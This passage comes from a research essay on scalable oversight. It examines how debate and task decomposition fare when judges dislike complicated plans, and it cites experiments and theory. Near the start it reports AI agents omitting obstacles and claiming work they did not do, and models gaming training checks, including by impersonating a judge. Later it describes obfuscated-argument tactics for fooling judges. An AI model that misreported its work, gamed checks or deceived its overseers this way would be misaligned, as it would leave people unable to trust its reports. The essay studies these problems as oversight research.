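Recent reports describe AI agents that leave things out when they describe their work, though mostly in reports of finished work and not in plans. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine leading AI systems fifteen open scientific problems, according to Inc. Russia. In 21 cases the system narrowed the task without saying so. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check of scientific honesty, most often because they described work that the system had not done. These counts are approximate because an AI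 judge checked the papers, and scientists agreed with it on research quality only about two thirds of the time.

OpenAI found a related problem in the two models it released in November 2026. Its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. These omissions make the work look smoother and simpler to a judge than it was.

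Training could produce these habits. The security startup Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that models often learn in training to pass a check without doing the task behind it. In its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Those tests covered cheating in general, and neither they nor the other two reports showed that a reward for short plans caused an omission. A better test would track an agent during training with a penalty on steps and check whether it writes down fewer steps while taking the same number of actions.

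## Debate before a judge who distrusts complicated arguments

Training on one judge's verdicts can turn a mild dislike of extra steps into a strong preference for thin plans. Debate adds an opponent who can tell the judge what the extra steps are for. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. How well debate works with a judge who dislikes complexity should depend on which side has the complicated plan. The evidence for that is mostly theoretical, because experiments on debate have used mystery stories, factual claims, maths and code.

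### How a debate narrows a dispute

In debate, two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, having been told, for example, to choose the AI that said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and developers train both AIs to win. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

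Two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate how a clinic should move its patient records to a new database. Alice proposes a five-step plan that includes copying the records, counting them and comparing fifty by hand. Bob proposes a two-step plan of running the vendor's conversion script on the live database and deleting the old one on Monday. A hurried judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that Bob's plan deletes the old records before anyone has checked the new ones. Bob answers that no check is needed because the script reports success only if it has converted every record. Alice replies that the script also reports success after skipping records it could not read, and she quotes the sentence about skipped records from the vendor's manual.

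The judge can now settle the dispute by reading one sentence, without opening the script or following either plan from start to finish. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of long documents like this, provided they cannot falsify what they reveal. If Bob stopped arguing about the script and argued instead that his plan was cheaper, he would lose, because under good play a debater who changes the subject has conceded. The debate continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until one side can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

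A full comparison of the two plans would cover cost, staff time and dozens of other matters, but the debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues argue that a line chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better. An amateur who couldn't judge the moves can still count the score at the end.

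Debaters can quickly narrow a dispute about a long plan to a single step that the judge can check. Suppose Alice predicts the state of a database after a 16-step plan, and Bob disputes her prediction. Alice also predicts the state after step 8, and Bob must say which half of her account he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the half he picks, narrowing the dispute to 8 steps, then 4, 2 and 1. A plan with 1,024 steps would need only ten rounds. The method works only if each step has a definite result, so it doesn't directly cover plans whose steps depend on chance.

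### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. On its own, such a program can solve only fairly easy problems. If one AI gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check. If two AIs debate, and the number of rounds can grow with the problem, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is working out who would win a length-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

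In principle, then, a weak judge could supervise much stronger AIs. But the theorem assumes that both AIs play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is designed for the problem and applies the right rule to every transcript. A person who marks down the longer plan applies a different rule. Perfect play would still find the answer that is easiest to defend to that person, but that answer might be wrong.

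The researchers call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different concern, that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts it has learned about the world. An AI might know from thousands of similar projects which kinds of steps tend to fail, but have no step-by-step argument to show a judge.

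"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) reports an experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels of each image. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This suggests that debate can help a judge with limited information, at least in a toy task. But the program wasn't biased toward short or long arguments, so the result doesn't show whether debate can overcome such a bias.

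### Which side has the complicated plan

The choice formula gives a rough idea of what a debate has to achieve. Suppose a debate makes differences in quality easier to see, doubling their weight from 0.1 to 0.2 per point, but leaves the penalty at 0.3 per step. The table uses these illustrative numbers to show how often judges would choose the better plan.

| The better plan is 10 points better and | No penalty, no debate | Penalty, no debate | Penalty, with debate |
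|---|---|---|---|
| four steps longer | 73% | 45% | 69% |
| four steps shorter | 73% | 90% | 96% |

When the better plan is the longer one, the judge's bias favors the worse plan, and the honest debater has to overcome it. The easiest way is to find one decisive flaw in the short plan. Alice could do this because Bob's plan deleted the only copy of the records. Flaws are also harder to hide in a short plan. If one of its steps conceals a lot of work, as "run the script" does, the opponent can make the defender spell that work out. Debate may therefore work well against plans that only look simple.

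However, the better plan's 10-point advantage might come from five small improvements worth 2 points each. A debate that follows one line of argument would cover only one of them, and if the judge considers nothing else, the quality term is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 against a complexity penalty of 1.2. The judge then picks the better plan 31% of the time, which is less often than without a debate. Alice could list all five, but her case would become longer and harder to follow, which this judge dislikes.

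Bob can also win without finding a real flaw in the long plan. Each objection gives the judge more to think about, and a longer plan has more steps to object to. If his objections make Alice's plan seem eight steps longer than his instead of four, the judge picks her plan 40% of the time, even though the debate has doubled the weight on quality.

The judge's bias against complicated plans helps when the worse plan is the longer one, because an AI defending that plan has to overcome the bias as well as the plan's flaws. The AI can weaken this protection by combining steps to make the plan look shorter. The protection would also fail if both plans were poor and the judge fit the noisy-evaluation model, because that judge overrates bad complicated plans.

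Researchers could miss these effects unless they report accuracy separately for pairs where the better plan is longer and pairs where it is shorter. If each kind makes up half of the pairs, the penalty lowers average accuracy without debate only from 73% to about 68%. Debate raises the average to about 83%, but nearly all the remaining errors are in pairs where the better plan is longer.

Training favours whatever wins more often, so if the better but longer plan wins 45% of debates, an AI will tend to stop proposing it. If that plan wins 69%, the AI will tend to propose it nearly every time. The most important question is therefore whether debate raises the better plan's win rate above 50%.

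### A threshold between good judges and bad ones

Irving and Askell similarly conjectured in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate amplifies the judge's abilities, for better or worse. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have come up with and check facts they would not have known to look for. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias could still produce unbiased debates, but one who gladly accepts whatever fits the bias would reward AIs for exploiting it. If this is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

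They call the threshold an intuition and warn that it may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The choice formula behaves this way. With a weight of 0.2 on quality, each extra step cancels 1.5 quality points. If a plan is 10 points better, the same judge is above the threshold when the plan is four steps longer, which requires a 6-point lead, but below it when the plan is eight steps longer, which requires a 12-point lead.

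An October 2026 experiment with people gives some reason for optimism. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, read a debate about it, and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. By design, about half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which researchers call consultancy, accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% to 48.8%). The five human experiments had 507 participants, but only some judged a debate on their own.

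The experiment suggests that debate could help people overcome a preference for simple plans, if that preference works like a prior belief. But the participants were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and evidence corrects a belief about a topic more easily than a habit of tiring of long plans. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had found a smaller gain, with debate raising people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%.

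The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study gave mixed results, although the paper's title suggests a clean contrast. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models started out far more accurate than the people did, so they had less room to improve. The researchers instructed some models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if it had the true belief (91% to 93%) and less accurate if it had the false one (13% to 8%), as would be expected if debate amplified existing beliefs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% despite the false belief. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the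 human judges.

Neither study varied how long or complicated the arguments were. Carro and colleagues asked debaters to keep each turn within 100 words so that people would pay attention.

In the clearest case of debate amplifying a judge's response to length, the judge favoured longer arguments, the opposite of a simplicity bias. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Google model on maths problems. One copy wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost all problems because of the judge's bias. The researchers think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default.

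Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer kept the judge from falling for long arguments. Debate training then reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, for example by writing comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as training went on. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Developers therefore have reason to limit length both when a judge needs short arguments and when a judge falls for long ones, and in both cases the points that are hardest to explain suffer.

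Kenton and colleagues also tested two changes that might seem to help a judge of plans, and both did worse than the ordinary version without a critic. In one test, the model wrote its solution in short numbered steps. In the other, the judge saw two solutions side by side. The model exploited the side-by-side judge faster, because that judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. With numbered steps, performance peaked lower and then declined rapidly. The researchers speculate that the formatting took some of the model's capacity away from the maths.

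In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates about programming tasks and logic puzzles and found that removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent criticism of the answer gave most of the benefit. Debate helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked much less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise.

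Elasky and colleagues didn't train the debaters, and rebuttals may matter more during training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, a round of rebuttal helped keep its verdicts accurate. Either way, the doubled weight on quality in the table assumes that the judge checks what the debaters say. Some judges check less when someone else seems to have done the checking.

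### Long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the 2018 theory, long arguments are harmless because the debaters need to follow only the branch that contains the error, but this requires someone to know which branch that is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, with human judges, and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

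The recipe starts with an answer the debater must defend, true or not. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to help support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then supports that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, either the answer was true or the argument contains several false claims from which almost anything follows. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

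RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes, illustrates the problem. An honest debater argues that the number has smaller prime factors, citing a quick mathematical test and a proof that the test works. A dishonest debater argues that it has none, and splits this claim in two: there are no factors below some number X, and none above it. The honest debater knows that one half must be false, but could say which only by finding a factor, which nobody can do. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step of the honest proof must be wrong without being able to say which.

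Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who might see that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. They found more realistic cases in physics. As far as they could tell, they could build a misleading argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying, and could not distinguish it from an honest one.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 500 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 4% chance of finding the error, and would need to check 475 to have a 95% chance. A judge who checks only a few steps will usually find them all correct, whether the argument is honest or dishonest. A long plan raises the same problem if one AI says it will work, its opponent says something in it will fail, and neither can say which step.

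A dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a long argument, so a judge might reasonably distrust long arguments in general. This rule is easy to follow, and it works because a short argument leaves no room to hide the flaw. A bias toward simplicity would have the same effect without any rule.

But honest arguments are often long too. An expert can reach a conclusion quickly with concepts built up over years, while a lay judge who lacks those concepts needs every step spelled out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that even when an AI's own version of a computation is short, the version a person can judge may be too long for the AI to write out. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two physics questions, each had around 30 claims even though less than half of it was written out.

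Honest arguments can also be fragile in the same way as dishonest ones, because one error among many necessary claims can make the whole argument fail. If an argument has 30 independent claims that all have to be true, a judge who is 96% sure of each should be only 29% sure of the conclusion. A judge who is 99% sure of each should be 74% sure. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed at least 99% confidence in individual claims to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. So even a careful judge who doesn't mind long arguments may reject a true conclusion.

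A judge who rejects every long argument loses AI help on the questions where it would be most useful. If the right answer has only a long justification and the wrong answer has a short, plausible one, the wrong answer wins, and AIs trained under such a judge would learn to give it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may let people check arguments too large to follow unaided, but that those arguments may still have to be small relative to the computing power developers use in training.

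### Asking how likely each part is to be wrong

One solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the full argument so that nothing is left to find. This gives up the main advantage of debate, that the debaters can focus on a small part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that advantage by giving the two AIs different jobs.

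Alice, the prover, claims an answer and splits it into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. He only says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The debate then continues as follows:

1. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims to examine and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice splits that claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
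3. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability with the one that his new numbers imply. Alice gains points if the two differ in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other.
4. They repeat this until the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the final score compares Bob's last probability with the person's verdict.

Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither AI can tell which it is. Bob says each claim is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten parts of that claim, he is off by about 1 percentage point. Because Alice's score is proportional to Bob's error, she gains very little, and Bob can beat the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

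Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win on average against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every smaller claim. They also proved that for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, including obfuscation, some Bob can hold down her average score with a limited amount of extra computing. That amount rises roughly eightfold with each additional claim Alice may list per round, so she can list only a few at a time, and a long plan has to be deeply nested.

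Stability means that small errors in the probabilities of the parts cannot cause a large change in the conclusion. The researchers measure it with a number, ρ (rho). If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of the studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4, whether there are thirty studies or three hundred. A plan with ten steps that all have to work has a ρ of 10, since a 1% chance of failure at each step can add up to a 10% chance that the plan fails.

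A low ρ is better for an honest prover, because getting a training signal takes on the order of ρⁿ debates, where n is the number of rounds of splitting. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and about 1,000 when ρ is 10. This form of debate therefore penalizes fragile arguments, and it penalizes length only as far as length makes an argument fragile. A long plan with backups and checks could do better than a shorter one in which everything has to go right, though a judge who counts steps would tend to prefer the shorter plan.

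If Alice argues honestly for the right answer but every way of splitting it into parts is fragile, Bob can still defeat her by giving low probabilities to many of those parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because their method cannot distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones. Their guarantees also hold on average over many questions, not in every debate. They corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after three of them found an error in the main theorem.

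At the end of the debate, the human judge decides only one small claim, which leaves less room for a dislike of complicated plans than comparing whole plans would. But the proof assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, and the researchers list systematic human errors as an unsolved problem. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how people would judge such a debate.

### When the longer side gains

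All of this assumes a judge who distrusts complicated arguments, but the most direct test with people suggests the opposite. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AIs debate who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side gave an account of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal, and could use only facts from the story.

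The researchers produced one ordinary debate per story. They then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit one of four weaknesses in a judge: anchoring (giving too much weight to what comes first), overlooking logical fallacies, being impressed by jargon, and verbosity bias. They made two versions for each weakness and each side of each story, which gave 64 altered debates and 68 in total. Because they altered the truthful side as often as the false one, they could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

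Each of 369 people judged one debate. They had to read every turn in order, spend a minimum time on each, and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. On average, the altered speeches raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

| What the altered side did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
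| Longer speeches with an extra reason | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Logical fallacies | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four effects was statistically significant by itself, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The longer side had the largest estimated gain, which is the opposite of what a simplicity bias would produce. Jargon, which makes an argument harder to follow, also appeared to help. The data are compatible with no effect of length, but they make a strong preference for the shorter side unlikely.

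The results probably overstate how much length helps an ordinary speech. Before showing the altered debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six language models. They kept a debate only if the change moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it, and they rewrote the rest. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so a judge could sensibly give them more credit.

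Only 30% of people could tell which side had altered speeches, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% against 63%). Speaking order mattered even more. People named the real culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among those who explained their decisions, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People chose for themselves whether to focus on evidence, so the better judges may simply have been the ones who did.

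The result doesn't show how people would judge plans, because the two suspects were equally simple answers and only the speeches differed in length. An extra reason in a speech adds support for the same conclusion, while an extra step in a plan adds something that has to go right or that someone has to do. A judge could therefore reward long speeches and penalise long plans in the same debate. Bob would then do best with a short plan and a long attack on Alice's, and a word limit on speeches would remove only one of these two advantages. Nobody has tested this combination.

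No published experiment appears to have set a better complicated plan against a worse simple one in a debate. The Planorama data would be a starting point, because they include pairs in which the plan with more steps worked better. Researchers could ask people to choose between such plans with and without a debate, and do the same for pairs in which the shorter plan worked better. They would also need to keep the speeches the same length as the plans varied, to separate the effect of plan length from that of speech length. Planorama's plans are short, so a test of how people handle really complicated plans would need longer ones that someone has carried out and measured.

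## Judging a plan that is split into many nested subtasks

Debate limits the judge's work by following one disputed line of argument. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling instead split a large task into parts, give the parts to AI systems, and ask a person to combine the results. A dislike of complicated plans can affect both how finely people split a task and which result they accept. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people choose coarse splits when finer ones work better, so the argument that they do rests on calculation and on studies of related questions.

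### Iterated amplification

In their 2018 proposal, Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting to see how a design turned out would take about ten years, and people's unaided judgments may be poor. Training would go as follows:

1. A person receives the question and asks a smaller one, such as which design would cost less.
2. A copy of the AI answers. The person asks more questions, such as which passengers each design would serve badly, and other copies answer those.
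3. The person reads the answers and decides which design is better.
4. The AI trains on the original question paired with the final answer, and so learns to answer such questions directly.
5. The process repeats with the improved AI as the helper.

At first the AI's answers are useless, so it learns only from questions that the person can answer alone. It can then help with slightly harder questions, and so on. Each round uses a single split, but the helpers have learned from earlier splits, so the final AI approximates a very large team working through a deep tree of subtasks. The trained AI does not keep the tree and may solve the task in a different way.

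To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person asks the smaller questions and combines the answers. That model then produces the training examples. In the experiments it learned from between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas learning the tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. As a result, a habit in a few thousand decisions can spread to everything the AI learns. Christiano and colleagues stress that no outside measure defines a good answer, since the goal is implicit in how the person combines the parts. If the person regularly drops a consideration to keep the comparison tidy, the AI will learn to ignore it.

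The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, split them into subtasks. The AI learned to solve the problems almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. This suggests that the procedure works when someone supplies a good split, but it doesn't show that people can find good splits for real tasks.

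### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, the user first trains an agent on a simple task by giving feedback on its work. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent's work on a harder task, and the user's judgments train the second agent's reward model. The second agent can then help evaluate a third agent's work, and so on.

Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. The user combines the reports into a verdict. As the chain of agents grows, the user relies on the helpers for a larger share of the evaluation.

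The user's list of aspects has to be complete, because the new agent may handle a neglected aspect in any way. If nobody checks whether the ending follows from the plot, training doesn't reward the agent for writing one that does. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list and another could criticise it for omissions. They leave open whether a helper's mistakes would grow or shrink from one agent to the next.

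In both methods, a preference for simplicity can enter at three points:

| Decision | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling | Possible effect of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a split | The person picks the smaller questions | The user picks the aspects to assess | Parts are too big, or an awkward aspect is missing |
| Judging a part | The person decides whether to rely on a copy's answer | The user decides whether to rely on a helper's report | A short, confident answer beats a careful one |
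| Accepting the whole | The person gives the final answer | The user gives the verdict | A tidy result passes although its parts conflict |

### Stopping the split too early

Suppose that a plan for replacing a hospital's computer systems is 64 pages long, and that people judge a part reliably only if it is 4 pages or shorter. Repeatedly splitting each part in half produces 4-page parts after four levels.

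| Levels of halving | Final parts | Units in each final part | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 31 |

A judge who prefers the shallower split and stops after two levels has a tree of 7 nodes instead of 31, but each of the four final parts has 16 units, four times what people can judge reliably. The tree looks simpler because the hard judgments are now in those parts. In the noisy-evaluation model, a judge learns little from parts that large and rates them close to what they expected beforehand, so a bad part can pass.

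The deep tree's penalty depends on what the judge sees. With the illustrative weights of the choice formula, each unit of complexity cancels 3 points of quality. The deep tree loses 6 points for its two extra levels if the judge sees only an outline and counts levels, but 72 points for its 24 extra nodes if the judge sees and counts every node. An AI that learned from such verdicts would split tasks into fewer, larger subtasks, much as an AI penalized for each step learns to pack several actions into one.

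A shallow tree can still be a good one. Splitting each part into four also gets the parts down to 4 units, with only two levels and 21 nodes, though someone then has to weigh four results at a time. Splitting the whole plan into 16 parts at once takes a single level, but someone has to weigh all 16 results together. If each result takes half a unit to report, that is 8 units to read, twice the reliable limit. The most that any one person has to take in at once is therefore a better guide to how hard a tree is to judge than the number of levels.

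All of this assumes that the parts are self-contained. If page 3 renames a field that page 50 relies on, reviewers who each see only 4 pages can approve both pages, and no one will notice the conflict unless someone higher up hears about the renaming.

### How errors build up

Suppose the tree's verdict is right only if all 31 nodes are right, and errors at different nodes are independent. If each node is right 95% of the time, the verdict is right about 20% of the time (0.95³¹). If each node is right 99% of the time, this rises to about 73%. For the verdict to be right 90% of the time, each node would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

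The shallow tree's large apparent advantage, with a success rate of about 70% (0.95⁷), depends on assuming that judges are as reliable on a 16-unit part as on a 4-unit part. If judges are right 95% of the time when they combine results but only 60% of the time on the 16-unit parts, the shallow tree is right about 11% of the time (0.95³ × 0.6⁴). The two trees tie when judges are right about 70% of the time on the 16-unit parts, or about 93% if the small judgments are 99% reliable. Splitting finely therefore helps most when small judgments are very reliable. When they are not, a judge who prefers the shallow tree may be right.

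Accuracy improves if whoever combines the subtask results can catch mistakes in them. In the shortest-path experiment, the program asked a copy of the AI for the next point on the route, checked that this point was connected to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't. If checks like this repaired 80% of the mistakes below the top node, the 31-node tree would be right about 70% of the time instead of 20%. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly with each extra level.

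Errors can also survive many rounds of checking. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on maths problems, each passing notes and code to the next. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The programmers solved four of the 40 problems they started. In the longest chain, a one-line bug survived to the last of 41 players, probably because ten minutes was too short to find it in a large program. One participant recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading, and making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that needed no knowledge of the rest. The experiment had no comparison group and used a chain of people, not a tree, so it shows that errors can survive many handoffs but not how often they do.

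If errors are systematic, so that all the nodes fail on the same 5% of tasks, the tree is right 95% of the time, which is far better than 20%. But nobody inside the tree notices the failures, because the person combining the results has the same blind spot as the person who judged the parts. Pooling several judges at each node would not remove this kind of error.

A preference for tidiness could cause such an error. Suppose that whoever makes each split leaves out the most awkward 5% of the material. After four levels, nobody has looked at about 19% of the task (1 − 0.95⁴), and the missing material is of the same kind in every branch. Two levels would lose about 10%, so the deeper tree is worse in this respect. Debate avoids part of the build-up by inspecting one path through the tree, which has five nodes here, but debaters can't dispute material that never entered the tree.

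### Judging arguments one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether human judges who each see one small part of an argument can together reach a sound verdict. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or not, using subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

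The data covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. With the settings that Ought chose, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, which is little better than guessing. It was 65% when they also saw quotations and 69% when they saw subclaims as well.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy on the deepest arguments was 67%, 59% or 55%, and the researchers could not establish that two levels worked better than one. The chosen settings also biased the method towards rejecting claims. At two levels, it accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

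At a more lenient setting, the method made the opposite mistake and accepted nine false claims. Ought attributed eight of these errors to individual steps that were too complex. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. Judges didn't notice that the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The opposing expert could not easily expose this gap because no quotation showed it directly.

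Judges were also systematically biased towards believing what they read, and their average estimates were mostly above 50% even for false claims. Ought proposed simpler steps and larger trees but had not tested them. The experiment doesn't show whether judges preferred simple arguments, because nobody chose between a shallow and a deep version of the same argument.

### How people choose a split

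People weigh the effort of planning when they split a task for themselves. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone walking from work to the post office who has never planned that route. Heading first for a familiar café may lengthen the walk a little, but it makes the route easier to work out. The paper's model scores a subgoal higher when the route through it is shorter and takes less computation to find.

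To test it, they had 806 people learn to move around small networks of eight places, drawn from a set of 30. People could see only the connections from where they stood, apart from a map shown between rounds. They then said which place they would aim for on the way to a destination. The model predicted their choices better than two rival theories of what makes a good split, but a simple rule, picking the place that the largest number of shortest routes pass through, did better still. People who more often named no subgoal tended to have taken longer routes (a correlation of 0.29), so splitting the task seems to have helped.

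This preference for simplicity is useful because it saves effort with little loss in performance. In oversight, though, a split that is easy to think of may have parts that are hard to check. "Convert the records, then switch over" is an obvious split for the clinic's database move, but it leaves everything difficult inside the first part. Correa and colleagues studied people planning their own routes, so their results don't show how people would judge a split that an AI proposed, or how many levels they would want. AI systems may share some of these habits. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that human-like subgoal preferences emerge in neural networks trained on similar navigation tasks.

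### Shallow and deep plans in JumpStarter

*JumpStarter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; since revised) comes closest to testing the effect of nesting depth itself. It presents a planning tool of the same name that turns a personal goal, such as moving to a new apartment, into a tree of subtasks and drafts something useful for each, such as a checklist or an email.

The software had difficulty determining when to stop splitting subtasks. People who had recently completed similar goals labelled 40 subtasks as ready to do or in need of further splitting. A model given no examples matched their labels 35% of the time, and the version the tool uses matched 69%.

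The researchers compared a shallow version of JumpStarter, which allows at most two further rounds of splitting after the initial list of subtasks, with a recursive version that can go deeper. GPT-4o simulated the users in 300 combinations of a goal and a personality, and GPT-5.5 scored the results from 1 to 7 without knowing which system had produced them. The shallow version scored 4.27 on average and the recursive one 4.20, a difference of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.130). The shallow version won 158 comparisons, lost 130 and tied 12.

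Part of this advantage looks real, because the recursive version scored 23% lower on avoiding contradictions, and a plan that contradicts itself is worse whatever the judge's taste. A bias towards short plans is also not the obvious explanation for a model's verdict, since models tended to prefer plans with more steps on Planorama's trivia questions. But GPT-5.5 was instructed that longer is not automatically better, which may have offset or reversed that preference.

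But nobody carried out the plans, so the scores measure how good they looked to the judge. Zhang and colleagues checked the judge against ten users' ratings of 20 outputs and found a rank correlation of 0.78, but those users had also rated plans without completing them. The judge also gave credit for reducing how much the user had to clean up or steer. A deeply nested plan does badly on that criterion if the user has to read all of it, but not if software handles most of the subtasks. The gap is so small that a slight bias in the judge could account for all of it.

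Both versions scored higher than a plan that GPT-4o wrote in one go, but the gap between them depended on how complex the goal was. On complex goals, the shallow version beat that plan by 6.4% and the recursive version by 6.0%. On simple goals, such as decluttering a home office, the leads were 4.5% and 1.3%. The shallow version beat the recursive one on 61% of the simple goals, but the win counts imply that the recursive version won slightly more often on the complex ones.

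This fits the 64-unit example. Once a part is small enough to handle, splitting it again adds results to combine without making any judgment easier. Most plausibly, extra depth did harm on goals that didn't need it and made little difference on the others. Even the complex goals were personal projects, far smaller than the work that scalable oversight is meant for. A test in which judges examined the same plan split to different depths, with planted errors, would better distinguish the judges' taste from a real advantage of one depth over another, because the researchers would know which parts were wrong.

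In logs from the researchers' studies with people, users split a subtask further in only 12.2% of 197 cases. They may have judged correctly that their goals didn't need more depth, or they may have run out of time, since each session with the tool lasted 25 minutes.

### Parts that stay hard to judge

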